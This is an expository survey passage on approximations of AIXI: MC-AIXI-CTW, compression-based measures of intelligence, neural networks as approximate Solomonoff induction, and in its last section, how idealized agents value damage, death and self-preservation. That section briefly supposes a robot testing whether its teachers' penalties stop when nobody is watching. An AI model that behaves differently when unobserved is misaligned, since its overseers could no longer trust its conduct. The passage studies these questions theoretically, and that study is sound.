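For each sample, the agent moves down a tree of possible histories, choosing its own actions and drawing percepts from the CTW mixture. When it reaches a history it has not tried before, it chooses random actions up to the horizon. It then includes the total reward in the average for each history it passed through. The agent updates the mixture on the imagined percepts during the sample and resets it afterward, so its plan accounts for what it would learn along the way.

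The agent chooses which action to sample next by the highest value of

average reward + C · √(ln(samples so far) / (samples of this action)),

where rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose C is 0.5 and the agent has sampled action A 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and action B 10 times, with an average of 0.5. A scores about 0.71 and B about 0.84, so the agent samples B next, in case its low average was bad luck. With unlimited samples, the estimates converge to the expectimax values.

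In the experiments, the agent planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead. It placed no value on information that would increase its reward only after that, so it had much less built-in reason to explore than AIXI. Veness and colleagues compensated by having it take random actions, less often over time. In tic-tac-toe, about 60 percent of its actions were still random after 500,000 cycles.

### The test tasks

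The table shows the resources MC-AIXI-CTW needed to come close to optimal play on eight small tasks. Veness and colleagues measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles without random exploration. The last column gives the result of a simpler planner that uses the same learned model, tries each first action and then continues at random.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Seconds per action | Reward per cycle | With the simpler planner |
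|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

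In the tiger task, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the tiger's correct location 85 percent of the time. Opening the more promising door loses 6.5 on average after listening once, but gains about 6.7 after two matching results. In the extended version, the agent must also listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door. The full tree search made a large difference only in this version. Veness and colleagues attribute the lack of a large difference elsewhere to their modest test tasks, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning many steps ahead.

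Kuhn poker uses only three cards and has a known solution. Against a perfect opponent, the agent can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average. MC-AIXI-CTW reached that level, but only after five million cycles.

Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree, from 1996, uses statistical tests to grow a single tree of contexts, and Active-LZ builds on a compression method. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task in the table. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not run on tic-tac-toe because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its statistical tests took too long for extended runs.

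The Pac-Man task is much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent senses only nearby walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Veness and colleagues report that the agent improved steadily, but the optimal score is unknown, so their results don't show how close it came to playing optimally.

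### What the agent cannot represent

The restriction to suffix trees removes most of AIXI's generality. In Pac-Man, the trees use only the last 96 bits of history, which cover less than four moves. If a robot sees a door code and needs it 1,000 steps later, a tree with this limit can't connect the code to the door, however much data the agent collects. AIXI can learn this environment because a short program can describe it.

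Deeper trees would help only up to a point, because CTW learns about each context separately. If a prediction depends on 20 earlier bits in an irregular way, the agent has to experience each of about a million contexts. Veness and colleagues thought their agent could not realistically handle real images or audio.

The method's total squared prediction error is guaranteed to grow only with the logarithm of time if the environment's rules never change, only a fixed number of recent cycles matter, and the trees are deep enough.

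### Asking better questions about the past

Veness and colleagues suggested replacing recent bits with arbitrary yes-or-no questions about the history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). They drew on Hutter's *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), which describes a search for a summary of the history that an agent can treat as its current state. A node in their tree might test whether the infection rate is above some level, and CTW averages over the resulting trees as before.

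Their main test was controlling a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity, which gives more than 10¹²⁰⁰ possible states. The agent sees only test results, and many people are untested. It can vaccinate or quarantine people according to how central they are in the network, or take no action. The penalty is 1 per person per step for quarantine and 0.5 for vaccination.

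Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 questions, too many to use at once. They selected questions that help identify when each reward is likely, including rare rewards. To do this, they repeatedly took a small random set of questions and removed those that made no difference, then kept the questions that remained most often.

With a weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine almost constantly, which ended the epidemic quickly. With a stronger vaccine, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only at certain moments. U-Tree and a newer decision-tree method did not improve. But the agent never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice is useless, because its questions did not provide enough information to show this.

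### Adding knowledge during a run

An agent with a fixed list of questions cannot recover if the list is bad. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent that can receive new questions from a human expert while it runs. The agent uses each new set to build a CTW model, which joins a mixture of models and can replace a weak one.

It is hard to decide how much weight to give a model with no record. The agent DynamicHedgeAIXI treats a new model as if it had made the mixture's predictions until then. If the mixture's total log loss so far is 500, the new model also starts at 500. It can then overtake older models quickly if it predicts rewards better.

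In the experiments, a program acted as the expert, replacing the lowest-weighted model every 4,000 steps with one that had a larger share of useful questions. DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than the two decision-tree methods on epidemic control and a small taxi task, although U-Tree was more stable at rock-paper-scissors. DynamicHedgeAIXI also improved faster than a version in which each new model inherited the weight of the one it replaced. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves a huge part of the learning to the expert.

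"Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents" calls DynamicHedgeAIXI the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far. Unlike AIXI, however, DynamicHedgeAIXI plans separately in each model and then averages the results. This amounts to assuming that it will know the right model after its next action, which removes the incentive to find out which model is right. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action with two steps left, this rule values playing safe first at 1.6 and taking the risk first at 1.567. It therefore plays safe twice, for a total of 1.4, while AIXI takes the risk and expects 1.567.

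### Errors that a planner seeks out

Any practical agent has an imperfect model, and planning can make the model's errors worse. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward for an action the agent has rarely tried, a planner will choose that action. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyzes this problem for agents whose model approximates a Bayesian mixture.

Let η be the model's excess log loss, in bits, on data collected by some earlier policy. For total rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi proves that the model's estimate of a new policy's value differs from the exact mixture's by at most

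δ + √(c · η · (ln 2)/2).

Here δ is the probability that the new policy reaches a situation it visits more than c times as often as the earlier policy did. With η = 0.01, c = 10 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.24, which is a large error for a model that is nearly perfect on its training data. Suwandi also shows that neither term can be removed.

MC-AIXI-CTW could therefore, like the dogmatic agent, predict the results of its usual behavior well but be wrong about a better alternative. Its random exploration reduces this risk.

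### Comparison with today's learned agents

The tasks from 2011 are now mainly of historical interest. Kim and Lee reused three of them in 2026, but only to compare AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW. MC-AIXI-CTW starts with empty counts, whereas today's most capable agents use large neural networks, which can handle text and images and apply knowledge from earlier training to new tasks.

Some recent agents still separate the model from the planner. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model receives the current state, a possible action and the rules the agent has worked out so far. It predicts the next state and reward in words, and the agent compares the predictions for different actions. This design resembles MC-AIXI-CTW's, with a language model in place of the suffix trees.

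CTW still has the advantage that its hypotheses and their weights are known exactly, whereas nobody can list them for a language model. Suwandi points out that a low training loss does not by itself show that a model is close to the ideal mixture.

The experiments also cast doubt on how much the mixture contributed. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) selected a single context tree and applied ordinary Q-learning to it. Their agent was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW and used less time and memory. In the epidemic task, Yang-Zhao and colleagues kept the mixture and the planner but chose the questions with random forests, a standard method. The agent's rewards did not improve and even fell. Designers could use AIXI's formula as a guide to combining learning and planning, but whether the agent learned anything depended on the models they gave it.

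## Compression and neural networks as approximate universal induction

Researchers can measure how well a large language model predicts, even though nobody can list the hypotheses inside it. The model's total log loss on a text, in bits, is almost exactly the size of the smallest file it can compress that text to. Researchers have used this link between prediction and compression to test how intelligent programs are, and to ask whether neural networks approximate Solomonoff's prior M.

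### From predictions to files

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to encode a text as bits. Suppose a model gives each letter of a text probability 3/4 of being A and 1/4 of being B, and the text is AAB. The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower three quarters to texts that begin with A. It divides that range in the same proportions for the second letter, and again for the third. The range for AAB runs from 0.421875 to 0.5625, and its width, 9/64, is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. The coder then writes the bits 0111, because every binary fraction that begins 0.0111 lies in this range.

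The decoder runs the same model. The number is below 0.75, so the first letter must be A, and the decoder finds the other letters the same way. The model can change its predictions after each letter, as long as the coder and the decoder make the same changes.

A range of width p always has room for a string of at most log₂(1/p) + 2 bits, and log₂(1/p) is the model's total log loss. In the example, the loss is 2.83 bits and the file takes 4 bits. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that the difference is negligible on a long text. Developers pretrain language models to minimize the average log loss per token (a word or part of a word), so pretraining directly improves compression. Doubling the probability the model assigns to the actual next token saves one bit.

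We can also use a compressor to make predictions. If it turns a text into a self-delimiting file of L bits, we can treat it as assigning the text a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. We can then predict how the text continues by comparing the file sizes for different continuations.

A compressed text file and its decoder together form a program that prints the original text. Their combined length is therefore an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, with an ordinary computer as the reference machine.

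### The Hutter Prize

Since 2006 Marcus Hutter has paid people to lower this limit for a particular text, now enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. Contestants submit a compressor and a self-extracting archive, a program that reproduces enwik9 exactly without any input. The score is the size of the archive plus the zipped size of the compressor.

The Hutter Prize requires the archive to contain its own decoder, because otherwise someone could put all of Wikipedia in the decoder and submit an empty file. For the same reason, the rules forbid programs from using outside data from dictionaries, networks or other sources. Each program can use at most 10 GB of memory and no GPU, and has to finish within about 49 hours on one core of the test laptop.

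The Hutter Prize pays €500,000 × (L − S)/L for a new record, where L is the previous record and S is the new score. The minimum improvement is 1 percent, and the fund does not shrink after an award. In April 2026, the record table in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* still listed an entry from 3 September 2024 by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll. Their program, *fx2-cmix*, compressed enwik9 to 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of its original size, and they received €7,950.

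The record may have been broken since then. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on a program that itself builds on fx2-cmix. It includes a pretrained component whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes, which shows how strongly the rules discourage large models.

### Language models as compressors

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) tested Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model with 70 billion parameters. Though trained mainly on text, Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. Its weights stayed fixed, so it had to adapt to each image or recording using only the data it had just read. Ebtekar and colleagues note that some researchers compare this kind of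 in-context learning to Bayesian inference, and even to Solomonoff induction.

Those figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, which is 140 times the size of enwik9. It saves about 15 bytes over PNG for every 100 bytes of image data, so it would have to compress more than 900 GB of images before the savings exceeded its own size.

Whether to include the model's size in the compressed size depends on what one wants to know. Two people who both have Chinchilla can send each other small files because the model is part of their shared background. An upper bound on the text's complexity without that background has to include the model's size.

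Later work has greatly reduced how much the model adds to the total compressed size. Tsai (2026) used existing language models without further training and compressed enwik9 to about 18 percent of its original size, counting the model. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed the same file to 105,388,353 bytes, or 10.5 percent, counting the decoder and all pretrained weights.

He's compressor uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with 163 million parameters. At two bytes each, its weights would take up about three times as much space as the whole entry. The compressor avoids storing them by training the network as it compresses. The entry contains only a smaller starting network, compressed to 4.33 MB. After each piece of text, the compressor updates the weights, and the decoder makes the same updates once it has recovered that piece. The network predicts poorly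 at first, which makes the file larger, so learning adds to the entry's size through log loss instead of stored weights.

*One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that compressing or decompressing the file takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs. The program therefore does not qualify for the Hutter Prize, where an improvement of that size over fx2-cmix would have earned about €24,000. Downing adds that a dozen compressors can beat the program's score, but they all combine several methods rather than relying on a neural network alone.

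### Compression as a test of intelligence

The Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia text rests on the idea that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. A program has to find regularities in a text to compress it, and Wikipedia contains regularities from many fields. Huang and colleagues tested the idea on about 30 language models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). The fewer bits a model needed per character of text, the higher its average score on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, with a correlation of about −0.95.

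This is strong evidence that prediction and other abilities improve together in models built and trained in similar ways, but weaker evidence about other programs. Developers now also train their leading models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which can raise benchmark scores without improving text prediction. Compression tests only prediction, whereas the Legg–Hutter measure also depends on how an agent chooses actions.

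The prize itself is more open to doubt as a test. Fraser (2026, *The Hutter Prize*) asks whether the winning programs learn grammar and meaning or just formatting, and suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9. The rules don't require a program to work on any other file, and fx2-cmix uses a transformation designed for Wikipedia and a chosen order of articles. Because the score includes the program's size, such tricks have to capture real regularities in the file, but they may be useless on other files.

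Specialized knowledge also helps little in compressing a file of this size. If knowing some chemistry saves 5 bits at each of 10,000 places in enwik9, the total saving is about 6 KB, less than a hundredth of a percent of the record size. A program benefits only if it can store the chemistry in less space than that. Large language models learn from far more text, so rare facts help them much more.

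### Networks trained on random programs

Good compression does not show that a network resembles M, but researchers can train one to imitate M directly. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues did this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs with a time limit and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time, without access to the programs.

A network trained on the outputs of programs has the lowest expected log loss when its predictions match the probabilities of those outputs. If the programs are random bits fed to a universal machine, the outputs follow Solomonoff's distribution M. If the programs also have a time limit, the outputs follow a computable approximation of M, and a network that reaches the lowest expected loss has learned to predict as a mixture of programs would.

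Grau-Moya and colleagues compared several kinds of networks, including transformers and older recurrent networks. The best networks matched CTW on data from random suffix trees, where CTW gives the exact Bayesian predictions. Larger networks did better on the output of random programs, and what they learned from it helped on other prediction tasks.

Like any approximation of M, a network with low average loss can still make large errors on sources that appear rarely in the training data. Training also does not determine what a network will do with sequences it has never seen. Ebtekar and colleagues argue from the no-free-lunch theorems that good results on new sequences cannot come from the training data alone, and that the networks must have had a helpful bias before training.

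*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extended the method with a program generator that evolves together with the network. This could help because many random programs print nothing interesting, and an adaptive generator can replace them with more useful ones. But the network no longer learns from one fixed distribution, so the argument that it will learn to predict like M does not apply directly.

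### The bias of untrained networks

How well a neural network works depends on which function it tends to learn out of the many that fit the data. People often say neural networks work because they can represent practically any function, but Ebtekar and colleagues call this explanation misleading because histograms can do the same.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), which Sterkenburg discusses at length. They used networks that compute Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The researchers set the weights at random many times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

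The networks computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f was roughly proportional to 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is a computable measure of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which replaces repeated patterns with references to earlier ones. A function that is 20 bits simpler is therefore about a million times more likely. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the result.

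This looks like Solomonoff's prior, but K̃ can differ greatly from K. Lempel–Ziv compression finds repetition, so it barely compresses the digits of π, which hardly repeat even though a short program can produce them. The experiment shows that small random networks favor one kind of simplicity on small problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that explains how such a bias could arise. The proof shows that in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings. A random setting that fits the training data is therefore likely to behave like a small network. Small networks can encode small circuits, which resemble short programs, but Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains open whether the bias extends to all short programs.

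### Singular learning theory

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, September 2026) connected M to a different measure of simplicity, the learning coefficient λ from singular learning theory. This theory studies models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions, and it uses λ to measure a model's effective size. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, but in singular models it can be much smaller.

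Troiani and Murfet consider n independent observations from a fixed source. Let C be the total log loss of the model with its best parameters, measured in natural-logarithm units. They prove that M's total log loss is at most

C + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term,

where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For a regular model with 1,000 parameters, λ is 500 and m is 1. After a million observations, λ ln n is then about 6,900, or 10,000 bits. If λ were 50 instead, it would be about 1,000 bits.

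The proof builds one machine that samples data from the model:

1. The machine divides the parameter space into small regions and chooses one at random, with the probabilities given by the model's prior.
2. It samples an observation from the model, using the parameters at the center of that region.
3. As it goes on, it divides the chosen region into smaller ones, picks one of them at random and samples again.

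For every n, this machine gives the data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of that given by exact Bayesian averaging over the parameters. M includes the machine, so by dominance M's loss exceeds the machine's by at most a constant.

The constant does not depend on the data or on n, but it includes the length of the model's description. The theorem requires a computable model that never gives any possible observation a probability close to zero.

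This connection between two definitions of simplicity is useful, but it does not show that neural networks approximate M. The bound limits how much worse M can be than a Bayesian predictor that averages over all settings of a network's parameters, and M could be much better. Ordinary training also adjusts a single set of weights step by step instead of averaging over all of them.

### Searching for short programs without a network

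A more literal way to imitate Solomonoff induction is to search for short programs that explain the data. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that does this without a neural network, and reports tests on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a different rule, which the solver must work out from a few pairs of before-and-after colored grids and apply to a new grid.

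AlexNot uses an evolutionary search to find programs that compress the examples well, trading off errors against program complexity. It keeps many candidates, which gives an approximate Bayesian distribution over answers. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search.

AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which had similar scores on the private puzzles but cost over 5,000 times as much. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, AlexNot reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, more than either achieved alone.

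The low cost is impressive, but the result gives little support to a universal prior. The puzzles' designers built the rules only from concepts that nearly everyone shares, such as movement and counting, and AlexNot's detectors draw on the same concepts. The detectors therefore serve as a reference machine on which the correct rules are short. Case and Danger see the project as evidence that searching for programs can complement neural networks, and do not recommend a return to AI without them.

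### Is "approximation of M" a useful description?

Sterkenburg objects to describing neural networks as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Any computable method counts as such an approximation on some universal machine. The description therefore fits bad predictors as well as good ones and cannot explain why neural networks succeed.

He raises a similar objection to the results of Mingard and colleagues. He finds it interesting that random networks tend to compute functions that compress well under Lempel–Ziv, and that this bias suits real data. But he thinks calling the bias a stand-in for the universal prior adds nothing, because one still has to explain which data it suits and why. He also thinks that telling developers to "approximate M" amounts to little more than telling them to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that advice required so much math.

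Ebtekar and colleagues reply that M^q, Solomonoff's prior with access to the observer's information, can serve as a baseline. Since no realistic predictor can do much better, researchers can ask where a real system falls short of it and whether limited computing power explains the gap.

This reply works if one chooses the reference machine before looking at the results. Suppose a network predicts 10,000 digits of the square root of 7,919 and gives each digit a probability of 1/10. Its total loss is about 33,000 bits. If a 1,000-bit program on the chosen machine prints these digits, M's loss is at most 1,000 bits, so the network does at least 32,000 bits worse. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to choose a machine on which a program for calculating a square root takes tens of thousands of bits, far more than in ordinary programming languages.

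So Sterkenburg is right that the label alone explains nothing, but comparing the network with M can still reveal a specific failure. The comparison can't measure the full gap, because M is uncomputable and an even shorter program might exist. It also doesn't show what causes the gap. The network could have calculated the square root quickly, so it fell short here because it didn't find or use the rule. On pseudorandom digits, the gap could be just as large even though no realistic predictor could close it.

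## Damage, death and self-preservation in an agent that stands outside its world

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and print its percepts. None of them describes the computation that chooses those actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. A robot running an approximation of AIXI would be part of the world it acts on, so a falling anvil could crush its processor.

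### The anvil objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this separation makes Solomonoff induction a poor foundation for real agents. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents his argument as a dialogue between a critic and a defender of AIXI. The critic worries that a robot running AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. AIXI's formula picks the best action at every future step, including those after the anvil lands, so it always assumes that something will still be there to act.

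AIXI would still make this assumption if the robot had a scanner for its own chips. It could learn to predict what the scanner shows, but it would still expect its later actions to be the best response to its history, whatever state the chips were in.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" and notes that they must be larger than their environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computable environment can contain it, and AIXItl needs far more time than the programs it considers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) therefore includes realistic world-models in its research agenda. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares) describes the task as using sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent.

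### What AIXI can learn about damage

An agent can avoid destroying its hardware without understanding that hardware. A short program can output blank images and zero reward forever once the anvil lands, whatever the agent does next. Such a program is a computable environment, so AIXI's mixture includes it.

Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle. It believes that dropping the anvil has a 1 percent chance of ending all reward and a 99 percent chance of changing nothing. Dropping the anvil then has a value of 0.495, so AIXI leaves it alone. It would drop the anvil only if it expected a higher reward from doing so, for example if it saw a 60 percent chance of raising its reward to 1.

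AIXI's choice therefore depends on how much weight it gives to fatal outcomes. Bensinger argues that it will give them too little. A program that prints everything AIXI has seen and then switches to endless zeros needs an extra rule for the switch, so there is always a simpler program that predicts AIXI will survive. If the extra rule takes 20 bits, the program that predicts death has about a millionth of the simpler one's weight.

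This is a serious problem for an agent with no relevant experience, but experience can change which program is simplest. A reader of Bensinger's essay imagined an AIXI that controls several machines in different places. When someone destroys one, AIXI can no longer see or act there. After a few such losses, "destroyed machines stop working" is a simpler rule than one that makes an exception for the last machine. Small injuries could teach a single robot the same lesson. Another reader, who had discussed the problem with Hutter, said Hutter thought AIXI would form a model of its body by watching itself act, as people see their own hand holding a pen.

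Teachers could also lower the reward whenever the robot starts to lift an anvil. Bensinger sees three problems with this:

- The robot learns what its teachers consider deadly, which may leave out unfamiliar dangers.
- Small penalties do not rule out a large reward at the bottom of a cliff.
- The robot may notice that the penalties come from people, and test whether they stop when nobody is watching.

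These are real problems, but most learning agents share them. One parent replied to the essay that without supervision his children would have been maimed or killed long ago.

AIXI has more trouble learning about damage that changes its choices. Suppose a magnet near the processor makes the robot turn right when AIXI's formula selects left. AIXI's record lists "right" as its action. The environment programs take that action as input and do not have to predict it, so AIXI learns nothing about how magnets affect its choices. It continues to plan as if its formula will determine all its future actions.

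A small change to AIXI lets it learn from such tampering. The modified agent ignores its record of past actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step, given its percepts. In the example, it calculates that it chose left, but its camera shows a turn to the right. It can then treat the mismatch as a fact about the environment and learn that magnets stop the robot from following the agent's choices. From the same physics, it can predict that an anvil would do so permanently.

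If the interference is computable, this agent gets exactly the same average reward as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that includes the interference. The proof covers only the exact, uncomputable agent. A real robot would run an approximation, and its past choices could differ from the recalculated ones even if nobody had tampered with it.

So the anvil objection fails if it means that AIXI cannot foresee losing its reward. But AIXI still cannot represent its own reasoning as a physical process, which limits what it can understand about upgrades. A faster processor would help a real robot make better choices, but AIXI's formula assumes that its future choices will already be the best possible. A robot may also suffer a fatal injury before it has had a minor one to learn from.

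### Death as lost probability

AIXI's mixture also includes programs that stop printing altogether. The probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the gap as the probability that the agent dies:

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action),

where the sum covers every possible next percept e. A policy chooses an action only after receiving a percept, so if none arrives, the agent never acts again.

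Death in this sense has the same value as being stuck forever in a state with zero reward, because neither adds anything to the expected total reward.

This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the range of its rewards. Suppose the discount weights add up to 1 and the agent has three options. It can live safely with a reward of 0.6 per cycle, take a gamble with a 50% chance of killing it immediately and otherwise a reward of 0.8 per cycle forever, or choose certain death. The table shows what happens when a designer subtracts 1 from every reward.

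| Option | Original value | After subtracting 1, death still worth 0 | After subtracting 1, death worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live safely | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Gamble | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Certain death | 0 | 0 | −1 |

No outcome is worse for the agent than death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and none is better if they lie between −1 and 0. Adding a constant to every reward usually makes no difference, because every policy collects the constant in every cycle. Here the agent collects it only while alive, so a positive constant favors policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative one favors policies that lead it to die sooner. The last column shows that the policies return to their original order if the designer includes an explicit death state and adds the constant to its reward too.

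Martin and colleagues prove these results for an agent that knows its environment. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, and surviving makes it more confident that it is safe. Suppose 1,000 agents live in a world that kills each of them with probability 0.1 per cycle. At first they consider this world and an otherwise identical safe one equally likely. After 50 cycles, about five agents are left. Each survivor's history is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, times as probable in the risky world as in the safe one, so each survivor is 99.5 percent sure that it is in the safe one. Its chance of dying in the next cycle is still 10 percent. The survivors have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but only the agents that died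 received evidence of the danger.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to zero along the history it experiences, even in a risky environment. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it never jumps off a cliff, for example, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

### Reading the gap as ignorance

A program can get stuck for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's body, so it is unclear why lost probability should measure the risk of physical death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that it does. They propose treating the lost probability as ignorance, meaning that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions and the agent does not know how to distribute their probability.

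Suppose outcome A pays 10 and outcome B pays 4. A semimeasure ν gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. If this gap means ignorance, the true probability of A could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, with B getting the rest, so the expected payoff is between 7 and 8.2. Theorists call such a set of possible distributions a credal set.

The Choquet integral gives a single value for such cases. For a payoff f that is never negative, it is

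∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity.

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability ν assigns to a payoff of at least b. Both outcomes have a payoff of at least 4, so this probability is 1 for b up to 4, which adds 4 to the integral. Only A has a higher payoff, so the probability is 0.5 for b between 4 and 10, which adds 3. The total is 7, the lowest expected payoff in the credal set. The Choquet integral equals this minimum for all the semimeasures considered here, so an agent that maximizes the integral prepares for the worst case.

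If the missing probability of 0.2 meant death with a payoff of 0, the value would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2. Solomonoff's normalization, which divides the probabilities by their sum of 0.8, would give 7.75.

When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral gives the same values as AIXI's usual formula, because the worst that could follow the gap is zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. The two readings differ in an example from Wyeth and Hutter, where action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2. Each use of action 2 has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives, and the reward in cycle t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1 under both readings. Always taking action 2 is worse if the gap means death, with a value of 2/3, but better under the Choquet integral, with a value of 4/3, because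 the lowest possible reward is 1 and the agent assumes it will receive at least that.

With the Choquet integral, adding a constant to rewards also no longer changes the agent's preferences. Lost probability always counts as the worst possible future, and the value of that future shifts along with all the others. If the designer subtracted 1 from every reward, the agent would use the last column of the table above and still prefer to live safely.

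Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to any utility function on histories that is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it. If the utility is also non-negative and lower semicomputable, the best achievable Choquet value is too. A program can approximate this value from below because the integral can only rise as the program finds more of ν's probability. This method fails if the gap means death and rewards are negative, because finding more probability can then lower the value.

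The improvement is limited because Leike and Hutter had already shown that a program can give guesses that settle on a nearly best action for AIXI, and a lower semicomputable value does not strengthen that result. Such a value may help prove that versions of AIXItl converge to the best value, depending on the strength of their proof system. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and that a better argument for some way of normalizing the probabilities might be preferable.

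### Agents computed by their environment

None of these ways of valuing death puts AIXI's reasoning inside its world. The most direct way to do that is to use one universal distribution to predict actions and percepts together, as if the same laws produced both. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* calls the resulting agent joint AIXI. Unlike AIXI, it treats its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

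Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment in which the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the total probability it gives to the correct rewards falls to zero. The proof uses Lattimore and colleagues' result that unnormalized M may never learn to predict repeated bits when the other bits are arbitrary. Normalization fixes this for deterministic environments. The failure may never arise in practice, because joint AIXI might never choose those action sequences. The next step is to give agents hypotheses that can include agents like themselves, which requires other mathematical tools.

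Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012. In the most radical version, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. The designer chooses the agent's initial bits, and the laws of the universe determine what happens to them.

This kind of model can represent harmful effects of computation that AIXI's framework leaves out. Suppose two programs always choose the same actions and earn a reward of 1 per step while they run. One overheats the processor and has a 10 percent chance of destroying it at each step, while the other has a 1 percent chance. The first lasts 10 steps on average and the second 100. AIXI's framework gives both the same value in any environment, because it evaluates only their actions. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt that Orseau and Ring's model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes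 so little. It states the design problem in full generality but offers little help in solving it.

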